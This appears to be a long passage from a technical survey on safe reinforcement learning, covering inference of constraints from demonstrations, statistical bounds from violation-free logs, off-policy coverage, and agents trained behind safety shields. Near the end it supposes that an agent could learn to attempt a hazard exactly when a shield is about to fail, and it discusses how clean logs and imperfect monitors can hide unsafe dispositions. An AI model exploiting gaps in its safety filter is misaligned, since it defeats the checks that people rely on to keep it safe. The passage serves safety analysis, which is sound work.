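A second paper, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), drops the assumption and uses distance instead. Unlabeled states count as reliably unsafe if they are further than a set distance from the nearest demonstrated states, and a classifier learns from those. The user has to choose the distance, and setting it to zero makes nearly every unvisited state forbidden again.

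They tested this method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders. In one comparison, the learned region covered 94% of the true hazard but was about twice as large as it should have been, with only 48% of it actually hazardous. Even so, a policy trained to avoid that region broke the true constraint on only 0.47% of steps. A low violation rate is therefore a poor test of whether a method has found the right constraint, since forbidding too much also keeps violations low. Peng and Billard make a related criticism in their first paper. When they reran a published comparison of two constraint-learning methods, the learned constraints were about equally accurate, and the difference in reward came from how the policies had been trained.

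### Many tasks, one constraint

An agent with one task leaves most of the map unvisited for reasons unrelated to danger. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) address this by observing experts with different goals but the same constraint. Someone who never opens the fridge while making toast may open it while making a salad. A place that nobody enters on any task, even when it lies on the best route, is much more likely to be forbidden by the constraint.

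The algorithm works like a game between two players who take turns. The first trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as it can under the current guess at the constraint. The second revises that guess to penalize whatever those policies do more often than the experts, using the data from all tasks to learn a single constraint.

Kim and colleagues also ask when the experts' occupancy measures determine the constraint uniquely. Each occupancy measure can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair, and a linear constraint as a flat boundary through that space. Determining the boundary takes as many independent points on it as the space has dimensions. Their lemma therefore requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which means 400 experts for 100 states and 4 actions. Each expert must use up the constraint's budget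 exactly. No expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others' or lie on the outer edge of the set of possible occupancy measures.

The last requirement rules out strict avoidance, because an agent that never enters a reachable hazard is on the outer edge by definition. The lemma can therefore identify only a budget that allows some visits.

Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery of the constraint too strong a goal. They prove that a constraint learned from enough tasks keeps new policies about as safe as the experts on average, if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones. This guarantee is weaker than knowing the constraint, and it gives little assurance about a task unlike any of the observed ones.

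Their experiments used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. With a single task and a constraint restricted to a linear form, the algorithm recovered a speed limit and a positional boundary almost exactly. The errors after ten rounds were 0.006 and 0.000, compared with 0.246 and 0.311 for their adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method. With noise added to the experts' actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but the policies it trained were as safe as the experts.

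The problem was harder in a maze, where the ant could pass through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The algorithm had to infer where the walls were from experts who went around them. With data from only one goal, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each goal and combining them afterwards also failed. When the algorithm pooled the data from all ten goals, it approximately recovered the walls.

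Later work also uses more informative data. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) generates the demonstrations that should be most informative about the constraint. It needs no examples of violations, and its tests included a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers a robot's limits from its work with a partner. With two mobile robots, the error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. With two fixed-base arms, including the partner's behaviour roughly halved the error. The partner has to adjust to what the constrained robot can't do, so its movements carry information that the constrained robot's own visits may lack.

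### States of no return

Even with perfect data, an inferred constraint may not be the one the designers intended. A driver who never hits a tree also never speeds straight towards one from a metre away. Both states are missing from the log, although only hitting the tree is a crash. In control theory, the backward reachable tube is the set of failure states and all states from which failure is unavoidable.

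Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers this larger set. They first show that an expert told to avoid only the failures has the same best policies as one told to avoid the whole tube. An expert inside the tube will fail whatever it does, so an expert that never fails never enters it. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which instruction the expert was given.

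Their second result covers an idealized version of Kim and colleagues' algorithm. In the first round, the best possible classifier gives each state s the score

log(ρ₀(s)/ρ_E(s)),

where ρ₀ is the visitation distribution of the unconstrained baseline and ρ_E is the expert's. This is the comparison between baseline and log again, made one state at a time. The score is infinite where the baseline goes and the expert never does. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, these infinite scores mark out exactly the tube.

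The proof assumes a baseline that reaches every state, which a bonus for randomness is meant to ensure. But the bonus can't get an agent through a closed door, so at H both distributions are zero, the ratio is undefined, and the theorem does not apply. Qadri and colleagues also concede that a real expert will rarely visit every safe state, so they recommend pooling tasks.

Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars, one agile and one sluggish, avoiding a round obstacle on about 200 combinations of start and goal. The tube was barely larger than the obstacle for the agile car, which can turn away at the last moment, but much larger for the sluggish car. In both cases the learned constraint resembled the tube that a standard solver computed, with some errors where there were few demonstrations. Earlier experiments mostly used agile systems, and Qadri and colleagues think this is why researchers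 had assumed they were recovering the obstacle itself.

The larger region can be useful. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the technique to train functions that keep a controller inside a safe set. For that purpose, a state from which failure is inevitable is as bad as failure itself. But the region is specific to one vehicle, so a constraint learned from the sluggish car would make the agile car avoid states from which it could easily have recovered. In a log, a well-avoided region therefore shows an engineer roughly where this agent can no longer avoid failure, and the hazard the designers had in mind may be only part of that region.

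### When the assumed reward is wrong

All of these comparisons depend on the baseline's reward. Suppose the agent has no constraint, and the engineer believes it is rewarded only at G when it also collects an item worth 10 at B2. Using the wrong reward, the engineer expects a visit to H on 82% of open-door runs, sees none in ten, and computes a ratio of 34 million in favour of a constraint. With the right reward, the baseline enters H on about 0.14% of runs and the ratio is 1.01. Collecting more data makes the error worse, because under the wrong reward each further run without a visit to H multiplies the ratio by 5.7.

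The opposite error is to give the baseline too little reason to enter H, which makes the missing visits seem unremarkable and hides a real constraint. This happens if H contains something the agent wants that the engineer doesn't know about. Including a training penalty for entering H in the baseline's reward has a similar effect, so the baseline should use the task reward alone, as the definition of an internalized constraint does.

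Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results imply that visits alone cannot determine both the reward and the constraint. Liu and colleagues explain that most methods therefore assume the reward is known and infer only the constraint. This assumption is easier to justify in robotics, where the reward often just favors the shortest path, than for an agent whose reward came from many sources.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this assumption. It takes unlabeled demonstrations from experts with different preferences and estimates both those preferences and the constraints the experts share. Only states that no expert visited can become constraints, so a place that one group dislikes is not treated as a constraint if another group goes there. A dislike shared by all the experts would still look like a constraint.

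Kim and colleagues describe an alternative by Lindner and colleagues that needs no reward. It treats any unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts a new policy to mixtures of demonstrated behaviours. As a result, the new policy can do very badly on a new task.

### Measuring the baseline instead

If the agent is a program, the engineer can take a more direct approach and train a second agent in the same way but without the constraint, then record which states it visits. p is then a measured frequency, so the engineer doesn't need to model how rewards lead to behaviour. The second agent will also share many of the first one's limitations, so a shortcut that this kind of agent never discovers won't be mistaken for one that the first agent learned to avoid.

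HASARD, a set of safety tasks built on the video game Doom (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), allows such a comparison. Its agents see only a first-person view. In the task Remedy Rush, an agent collects health items and has to avoid items that incur a cost. At the easiest level, an agent that ignored costs earned a reward of 50.8 and incurred a cost of 52.4. A constrained agent, trained with PPOPID, earned 38.2 at a cost of 4.9.

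For their benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues also drew heatmaps of the constrained agent's location over the latest 1,000 episodes at five points in training. The agent began by wandering at random and bumping into walls. It then roamed the map in a risky way that brought high rewards and high costs, restricted its movements to reduce the cost, and finally widened them again while staying within its budget. The risky phase is a rough baseline for the later ones because it shows the same agent on the same map before costs had much influence on it.

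Scobee and Sastry's ratio is too strict a test for this agent, which learned to stay within a cost budget rather than obey a hard constraint. The ratio would be zero because the agent still picks up some harmful items and their method allows no violations. But the agent's cost is less than a tenth of the unconstrained agent's, which is evidence that training made it more careful.

Visits to harmless places are also worth checking, because an agent can keep its costs low by going to fewer places altogether, as the heatmaps show for the cautious phase. An extreme case is another agent at the hardest level, trained with costs subtracted from its reward. Its cost was 0.02, against 68.3 for the agent that ignored costs, but its reward was only 0.01, against 53.2. It was collecting practically no health items either, so we can't tell from these figures whether it was avoiding the harmful items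 or doing almost nothing.

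## How much a log without violations can rule out

An agent that enters the hazard only occasionally can still produce a clean log. Suppose that each of n independent episodes has the same probability p of containing a violation. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean log would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

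The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who reported operations without complications use this "rule of three" when n is above 30.

| Clean trials (n) | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
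| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The 95% means that the method gives a bound below the true violation rate for at most 5% of logs, whatever that rate is. If the violation rate equals the bound, Scobee and Sastry's likelihood ratio for a hard constraint is exactly 20.

Testers can also choose a rate and work out how many trials they need. *ProbTest* (2025), a tool for testing programs that behave randomly, runs a test 299 times to catch failures that occur in 1% of runs, and 2,995 times for failures that occur in 0.1%. For trained agents whose failure rate was above the chosen limit, it found a violation at least 99% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 90% confidence, so about 45 episodes without a violation are enough to bound the rate at 5%. After a single violation, testers need more episodes to reach the same bound. At 95% confidence, one violation in 1,000 episodes raises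 the bound from 0.30% to about 0.47%.

### What the bound assumes

The trials have to be independent. A thousand replays of the same episode with the same random seed count as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an automatic evaluator, found no false detections among 20 components, which puts the upper limit on the false-detection rate at 13.9%. Counting components separately under each set of conditions gives 54 clean results and a limit of 5.4%, but results for the same component under different conditions are hardly independent, and the paper treats this figure as descriptive only.

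The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance. A tester who restarts the count after every violation and stops after 1,000 clean episodes in a row will eventually pass any agent that can produce such a run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes that bounds built for a fixed sample size generally lose their guarantee if the stopping point depends on the data.

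A log may also have no violations because the monitor missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any zero count how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If a monitor catches only half of all violations, the bound on the true rate doubles, so 1,000 episodes with no recorded violations give a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

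The bound doesn't take prior knowledge into account, which can make it too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, although the older agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. A prior centred on that older rate gives a limit of 0.11%. The choice of prior matters most when there is little data. After ten trials without an event, priors that are all meant to be neutral give limits from nearly zero to 23.8%.

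Some violation rates are too low for any practical test to detect. If an agent violates a rule once in a million trials, 1,000 trials will come out clean 99.9% of the time, and a clean result would be about as likely if the rate were half or a tenth of that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for a given scoring rule and a maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which no clean result is informative evidence of safety. A bound on the violation rate also doesn't account for how bad a violation would be. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* points out that sampling cannot bound the expected harm if there is no limit to the possible harm.

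### Counting exposures instead of episodes

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 episodes without a violation, but the door was open in only 12 of them. In the other 988, the agent could not have entered H whatever it had learned. The 1,000 episodes put an upper bound of 0.3% on the overall violation rate. But only the 12 episodes with the door open give evidence about q, the probability that the agent enters H when it can, and they put an upper bound of only 22% on q.

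The two figures are consistent, because the overall rate is the share of episodes with an exposure multiplied by the rate per exposure, and 0.012 × 22% is just under 0.3%. But they lead to very different predictions if the door is open more often. If it is open in half of all episodes, an agent with a q of 22% will enter H in 11% of episodes, about 37 times the overall bound. Lowering the bound on q to 1% takes 299 exposures, or about 25,000 episodes at the logged rate of opening.

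Even so, it is common to divide the number of violations by the number of episodes. The violation rate in *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents built on AI models, is an average over all runs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash counts for automated cars are not estimates of risk until someone defines what counts as an opportunity for a crash.

Road-safety researchers have argued for decades about what counts as an opportunity for a crash. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts* finds broad agreement that exposure means the number of such opportunities. In practice, researchers have measured exposure by street crossings, miles travelled or the population of a district, among other things, mostly because those were the data they could get. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure* (2015)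 proposes counting events that could lead to an accident, such as two road users coming close to each other, and treating each as a trial. Risk is then the share of these events that end in an accident.

An agent's log can support this kind of count if it records enough about the environment. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Mark every step at which some available action, or a short sequence of them, would have taken the agent into the hazard.
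2. Remove steps at which a shield or an operator would have stopped it, unless the log also records the action the agent proposed.
3. To test for an internalized constraint, keep only the steps at which entering would have raised the task return.
4. Join consecutive marked steps into one encounter, because an agent that waits at an open door for 50 steps has not had 50 independent chances to enter.

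The definition can also be too narrow. Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen (2015) warn that counting only the events that could result in an accident can hide the factors that cause accidents. Suppose two agents each fall into a hazard once, but one reaches the edge 1,000 times and the other, which keeps its distance, reaches it only ten times. The first agent looks a hundred times safer per visit to the edge. If part of what an agent has learned is to keep its distance, the count should start earlier, for example whenever the agent reaches F with the door open. Reporting how often exposures occur alongside the rate per exposure also helps.

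### Statistics that hide a hazard

The log may contain violations that are hard to see in a summary of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, step 200 has a weight of about 0.0013 in the occupancy, compared with 0.0099 for step 1. An agent that enters a hazard at step 200 of every run therefore has about the same occupancy there as an agent that enters at step 1 on 14% of runs. The two agents differ clearly in the share of runs with at least one entry, which is 100% for the first and 14% for the second.

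A low average cost can hide a rare disaster. An average of 10 per episode, under a budget of 25, could come from 99 episodes with a cost of zero and one with a cost of 1,000. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates limits for the whole distribution of losses, not just its mean.

Coarse categories can merge safe and unsafe states. If a log records that the agent was at F but not whether the door was open, the engineer can't pick out the 12 exposures among the 1,000 visits to F. The agent took the long route on all 1,000 visits, so the engineer might conclude that it takes the short route from F at most 0.3% of the time. That bound holds for visits to F overall, but not for visits when the door is open.

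Finer categories create a different problem, because the log leaves nearly all of them unvisited, including harmless ones. For example, dividing each of ten sensor readings into ten ranges creates ten billion cells, and a log of a million steps can reach at most one in 10,000 of them.

In large state spaces, engineers fit a density model, which estimates how concentrated the visits are around any point, including points the agent never reached. The simplest version spreads each recorded visit over its surroundings with a bell curve. If the curve has a standard deviation of one metre, a hazard one metre from the agent's usual path gets a density 61% as high as the path, even if a wall separates them. A narrower curve reduces this blurring but leaves more gaps between recorded visits. Neural networks can learn better which states are similar, but then the estimate near the hazard depends on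 what the network learned from other places.

The choice of method can matter greatly. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compares scores for detecting robot failures using only successful runs as a reference. On 150 test runs of one task, the simpler scores, including one based on clustering, were similar for failing and successful runs, so most runs were marked as successes. Scores from models trained for the purpose separated failures from successes better.

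### Predicting one policy's visits from another's data

Off-policy evaluation uses logs from one policy to predict which states another would visit, without running the second policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the policy that produced the logs the logging policy and the one under study the target policy.

The basic method gives more weight to runs that the target policy would produce more often than the logging policy does. Suppose the door is open throughout, the logging policy enters H on 5% of runs, and the target policy would enter on 50%. Each run through H then gets a weight of 50/5 = 10, and each run on the long route gets 50/95, or about 0.53. In 1,000 runs, about 50 go through H, so the estimated share for the target policy is 50 × 10/1,000 = 50%, which matches its actual rate.

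Now suppose the logging policy enters H on only 0.1% of runs, so the weight is 500. The estimate is 50% if the log contains one such run, 100% if it contains two, and an impossible 150% if it contains three. There is a 37% chance that the log contains none, which makes the estimate zero. The method is right on average, but the estimate from any single log can be far off, and the most likely error in this example is to predict that the target policy never enters H.

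Large weights are often clipped, or capped at a maximum. Ek and colleagues explain that this reduces variance but introduces bias. For a rarely visited hazard, the bias makes the target policy look safer than it is. With a cap of 50, one run through H gives an estimate of 5% instead of 50%. Long runs worsen the problem because the weights multiply at every step. If the target policy is 1.2 times as likely as the logging policy to take each of 50 recorded actions, the run's weight is about 9,100.

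Working with occupancies avoids multiplying weights over a whole run. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) estimates a target policy's visits step by step, fitting a density to the data at each time step and clipping where the data are thin. One can also estimate the ratio μ(s, a)/d(s, a) directly, where μ is the target policy's occupancy and d is the share of the data on each state-action pair. One way to do this is to train a classifier to distinguish the target policy's visits from those in the data.

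The largest value of this ratio is the concentrability coefficient:

C = max μ(s, a)/d(s, a), over all pairs of state and action.

If a target policy always uses the short route, μ(H) is 0.09. If the logging policy uses that route on 1% of runs, d(H) is 0.0009 and C is 100. If it uses the route on only 0.01% of runs, C is 10,000. If it never uses the route, d(H) is zero and C is infinite, and more data from the same policy will not help. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that in this case no method can reliably improve a policy without further assumptions, and recommends checking coverage before deployment and holding off on deployment if coverage is poor.

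Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prefer an average version of the coefficient because the maximum can be very large even when the data are good enough for learning. In one version of their example, an action makes up 1 in 10,000 data points and the target policy takes it 1 time in 100. The maximum ratio is 100, but the average version is only about 1.4. That low average may be fine for estimating reward, but if the rare action is the step into the hazard, it doesn't reflect how little data there is on that action. If the action is missing from the data, both versions are infinite.

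Some methods report the gap in coverage instead. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) drops the part of the target policy's occupancy that the data do not cover. If the data contain only the long route and the target policy takes the short route half the time, the remaining occupancy adds up to 0.5 instead of 1, so the data do not cover half of the agent's discounted time. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) uses the probability that an episode ever reaches a poorly covered pair, which is also 0.5 here. That probability depends on the true environment, and the paper does not claim that it can be estimated from a finite dataset.

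### Certificates for trained policies

Running the finished policy avoids the problem of using another policy's data. Haroon and Fleming (2026) did this in *Certified Safety Curation* for policies trained to imitate selected trajectories from existing datasets. They trained 75 policies, using five seeds on each of fifteen simulated tasks, and each episode had a cost budget of 20 or 25.

Their main certificate covers the trajectories in the training data, not what the policy goes on to do. It uses 200 labelled trajectories to establish that at most 25% of the selected trajectories exceed the budget, and the chance of a false certificate is at most 10%. Even when trained to imitate only trajectories within budget, policies exceeded the budget on three of twenty tasks.

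They therefore also tested the policies, first with 100 episodes per seed, or 500 per task. For Ant, the upper limit on the chance of going over budget was 0.5% at 90% confidence, which is what the zero-violation formula gives for 500 clean episodes. For PointCircle2, it was 86.7%. These limits apply to a policy picked at random from the five seeds, not to each policy separately. On PointCircle1, three seeds had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had 59.1 and 27.6, over the budget of 25.

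Bounding each policy's average cost took more data. An episode could cost up to 1,000, and with only 100 episodes this range alone adds about 71 to the bound, nearly three times the larger budget. Haroon and Fleming ran 2,000 fresh episodes per policy and certified ten of the fifteen tasks on every seed. Fifteen of the 75 policies failed. For eight of these, the median episode was over budget. Such failures are easy to find, because a policy that goes over budget at least half the time has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying within budget for ten episodes. The other seven need longer tests.

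Both sets of policy certificates cover episodes in the same simulator, with starting states drawn from the task's usual distribution. Their unit is the episode, so they do not give a violation rate per encounter with a hazard.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) also samples runs of a trained policy, but uses them to draw a boundary around the states from which the policy behaves safely. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses the visited states, and the boundary is a linear function of the compressed states. The guarantee depends on the number of runs, the number of violations and the number of parameters in the boundary. With no violations and one parameter, the theorem reduces to the zero-violation bound, and 1,000 runs would limit the violation rate to 0.7% at 99.9%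 confidence.

Their actual bounds, also from 1,000 runs at that confidence level, were much higher. For a simulated four-legged robot, the violation probability was bounded between 11% and 41%. After further training on starting states likely to lead to doubtful regions, the range was 9% to 18%. For balancing a pole on a cart, the range was 21% to 48% before the further training and 10% to 15% after it.

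These guarantees cover runs from the starting states used when the boundary was drawn, and they assume the sampled runs are representative of deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to meeting safety constraints. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that its certificates for AI agents also depend on assumptions about modelling and transfer that audits do not test.

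## Agents trained behind a safety filter

A bound from clean runs applies to the whole system that produced them. If a shield (roboticists usually call it a safety filter) was running, that system includes both the agent and the shield, and the shield may be the only reason the runs were clean. Engineers often train agents with a shield because it reduces accidents during trial and error.

### How a shield decides what to block

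A shield needs a model of the environment, a set of unsafe states and a limit on acceptable risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′), summed over the possible next states s′,

where m(s′) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ that any policy could achieve in the steps that remain. If s′ is itself unsafe, m(s′) is 1.

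With the door open, stepping from F towards H has a risk of 1. Suppose the floor at F is slippery, so that an agent starting the long route slides into H 3% of the time, a risk of 0.03. A shield with a 5% limit blocks the short route and allows the long one, so the shielded agent still enters H on 3% of runs. Risks can also add up, because each action's risk is calculated as if every later choice will be as safe as possible. An agent that takes a 5% risk at each of ten decisions has a 40% chance of an accident, even though the shield would allow every step.

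A pre-shield removes actions that exceed a risk limit before the agent chooses. If every action exceeds the limit, it leaves only the least risky one. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces a risky one with a fallback, such as braking. When actions are continuous, as with speed and steering, the filter usually substitutes the closest safe action.

### Whose behaviour the log records

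Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the policy that results from blocking as

π_S(a|s) = π(a|s) S(s, a) / Z,

where S(s, a) is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one, and Z is the total probability that the agent gives to allowed actions. Suppose an agent at F with the door open gives the short route a probability of 99% and the long route 1%. The shield blocks the short route, Z is 0.01, and the agent takes the long route with probability 0.01/0.01 = 1. An agent that gave the short route only 1% would leave exactly the same log.

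With a post-shield, engineers can also log the actions the agent proposes, so its encounters with the open door still count as exposures. A pre-shield provides no such evidence, because it removes unsafe actions before the agent can propose them.

### What a blocked action teaches

Whether the agent learns anything from the shield depends on how the shield's interventions affect its reward. Suppose a post-shield replaces every step towards H with a step to B1. Proposing the short route and proposing the long one then both return 0.6561, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it stores a separate probability for each action and started at 50%, it stays at 50%, just like the agent that never saw the door open.

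In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the term "action aliasing" for cases where many unsafe proposed actions map to the same safe action. These proposals earn the same return, however far each was from being safe. For example, a robot that tries to drive at a wall at 5 metres per second is given the same safe action, and the same reward, as a robot that tries to do so at 2 metres per second.

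The choice of fallback can change this. If the shield instead makes the agent wait one step at F, the blocked proposal delays everything after it and the return falls to 0.9 × 0.6561, or about 0.59. The agent then learns to propose the long route. It would probably keep doing so for a while after somebody removed the shield, though it has learned only about the delay, not about H.

### The Snake experiments

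In 2022, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested what agents retain from shielded training, using a two-player version of the game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. While a snake moves along a corridor, its shield calculates the collision risk of each corridor the snake could take at the next crossing and blocks those above a limit. If none is below the limit, the shield allows the safest.

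The main experiments compared four training conditions, each lasting 270,000 steps: no shield, an ordinary shield with a risk limit of 1%, and "informed" shields with limits of 1% and 50%. An informed shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for every action it blocks, so the agent gets some feedback on actions it never carries out.

One agent had a reward that encouraged risk. It received +10 for an apple, +100 for a win, −100 for a defeat and −50 for a tie. The agent had to move close to its opponent to cut it off. After training, the agent from each condition played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a 1% shield.

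| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Wins lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 | 184 |

The four agents were nearly indistinguishable with the shield on. When it was off, the agent that had trained without it did best, by a margin far too large to be explained by chance variation between games. Chance differences in training are harder to rule out, because each row of the table describes a single trained agent.

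Win counts don't measure safety, however, because a snake also loses if its opponent finishes its apples first. With the shield on, agents lost only in this way. Without a shield, the second agent failed to win 302 games, and the table doesn't show how many of them ended in a crash. The evidence on collisions is a set of curves from tests during training. Every 10,000 steps, the experimenters switched off the shield and ran 1,000 games. The risk-taking agent collided least often in these tests if it had trained without a shield, and it collided more often even if it had trained with the strict informed shield.

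The experimenters also trained a more cautious agent, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent. This agent also had the fewest collisions after training without a shield. The informed shield clearly reduced its collisions compared with the ordinary shield when the limit was 1%, but not when it was 50%.

During training the order was reversed, and every shielded agent earned more than the unshielded one. An engineer who looked only at the training results would have picked the wrong agent to run without a shield. The paper suggests that agents learned less from informed shields than from real crashes because the shields penalize choosing a corridor that might lead to a crash several steps later, which makes the danger harder to learn.

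### Fading the shield out

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried removing the shield partway through training. In their six grid tasks, the agent observes only part of the state. In one, a rover has only noisy readings of its position and battery level. The shield was on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

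Agents that never had a shield averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards. Agents whose shield was removed suddenly averaged 1,867 and 502, while those whose shield was removed gradually averaged only 27 and 5. Agents that kept the shield had none. Gradual removal lets an occasional unsafe action through, so the agent learns the consequences while the shield still stops most of the others. The 27 violations during training helped the agent learn, and they would appear in its training record as visits to the hazard.

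Even when the shield was removed suddenly, these agents were safer than those trained without one, the opposite of the result in Snake. One likely reason is that these agents kept training after the shield was removed, while the Snake agents went straight into test games. Rewards were also so rare in the grid tasks that unshielded agents often learned little at all.

### Training agents not to need the shield

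More recent work has had some success with penalizing agents when the filter corrects them. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach a goal among obstacles on a flat map. Their filter limits how fast the agent may approach an obstacle, and the limit tightens as the agent gets closer. If the agent proposes a velocity that breaks the limit, the filter substitutes the closest velocity that doesn't. They also penalized the agent based on how far its proposal broke the limit and how much the filter changed it. They tested the agents on 1,000 random maps.

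| Training | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | 51.4% | not tested |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Penalty only | 91.9% | not tested |
| Filter and penalty | 92.7% | 99.0% |

When tested without the filter, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent that had never had one. Both would lose a point for each collision, but the filter prevented collisions, so the filtered agent never lost a point for one during training. The penalty alone worked almost as well as the penalty and filter together, which suggests that the penalty taught the agent to avoid collisions, while the filter prevented collisions during training and made training faster. With random disturbances to the agent's movement, the gap between the two widened from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

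Yang and colleagues describe the agent trained with both as having internalized the constraint, but it had done so only in part, since it failed on 7.3% of maps without the filter and on 1% with it. They also ran a humanoid robot without a filter, and it avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. That comes closer to the definition of an internalized constraint than an ordinary clean run does, because the command was pushing the robot towards the hazard.

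Penalties worked much better here than in Snake, perhaps partly because they took a different form, though the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. The snakes received a fixed penalty of 100 for any blocked action, while Yang and colleagues' penalty shrank as the proposed action came closer to being safe. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier studies also found that agents often performed better with penalties proportional to the correction than with constant ones.

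A penalty does not guarantee that an agent will stop proposing actions that the filter corrects. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out that an optimal agent would never propose such actions, but that real training may stop short of this, depending on the weight of the penalty. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates updates that improve task performance with blocks of updates that make the policy itself safer, rather than combining task and safety in one score.

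### If the shield always stays on

Perhaps none of this matters if nobody ever removes the shield. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but see no problem as long as the filter also runs after deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) supports this position. It treats the filter as part of the environment and proves that a policy that is nearly optimal in that environment is safe and nearly as good as the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter. In the running example, the agent with the shield on gets 0.6561, the most any agent can get without entering H, whatever it would have done at the open door.

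The theorem requires every run to start in a safe state, and the environment and the filter to stay the same over time. The filter must also be perfect, meaning it steps in exactly when an action would lead to a state from which the agent's safety could no longer be guaranteed. In the paper's tests with a simulated car, one filter used simulation to check whether the car could still stop, and it allowed no violations. Another filter relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods in the comparison.

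Carr and colleagues prove that their model-based shield can keep an agent out of bad states even if every probability in the model is wrong, provided that the model includes every transition that can happen. If the model leaves out the possibility that the door opens, the guarantee no longer holds. The shield in the Snake experiments looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can let the agent into a position where every option is dangerous. Its computing time also has no upper limit, so the agent has to be able to wait for an answer.

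Changing the shield also causes problems. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each shield update in effect gives the agent a new environment, and its reward drops and recovers only as it adapts. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to "cooperate with the filter" and describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. Some engineers instead add a shield only after training, for example to repair a controller that fails in new patients.

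If the shield is imperfect, the agent's own disposition again affects how often it enters H. Suppose a shield misses 1 in 100 attempts to enter H, at random. An agent that tries at every exposure gets in on 1% of them, while an agent that tries on 2% of exposures gets in on 0.02%. If the misses instead follow a pattern the agent can observe, training with the shield could make matters worse, because the short route returns 0.81 and a return-maximizing agent would learn to try it when the shield is about to fail.

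### Learning about a hazard without going there

An agent can also learn to avoid a place it has never been near. The trap experiment in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* did this with invented trajectories:

1. Random policies explore the environment, and a model learns from the data how one state leads to another.
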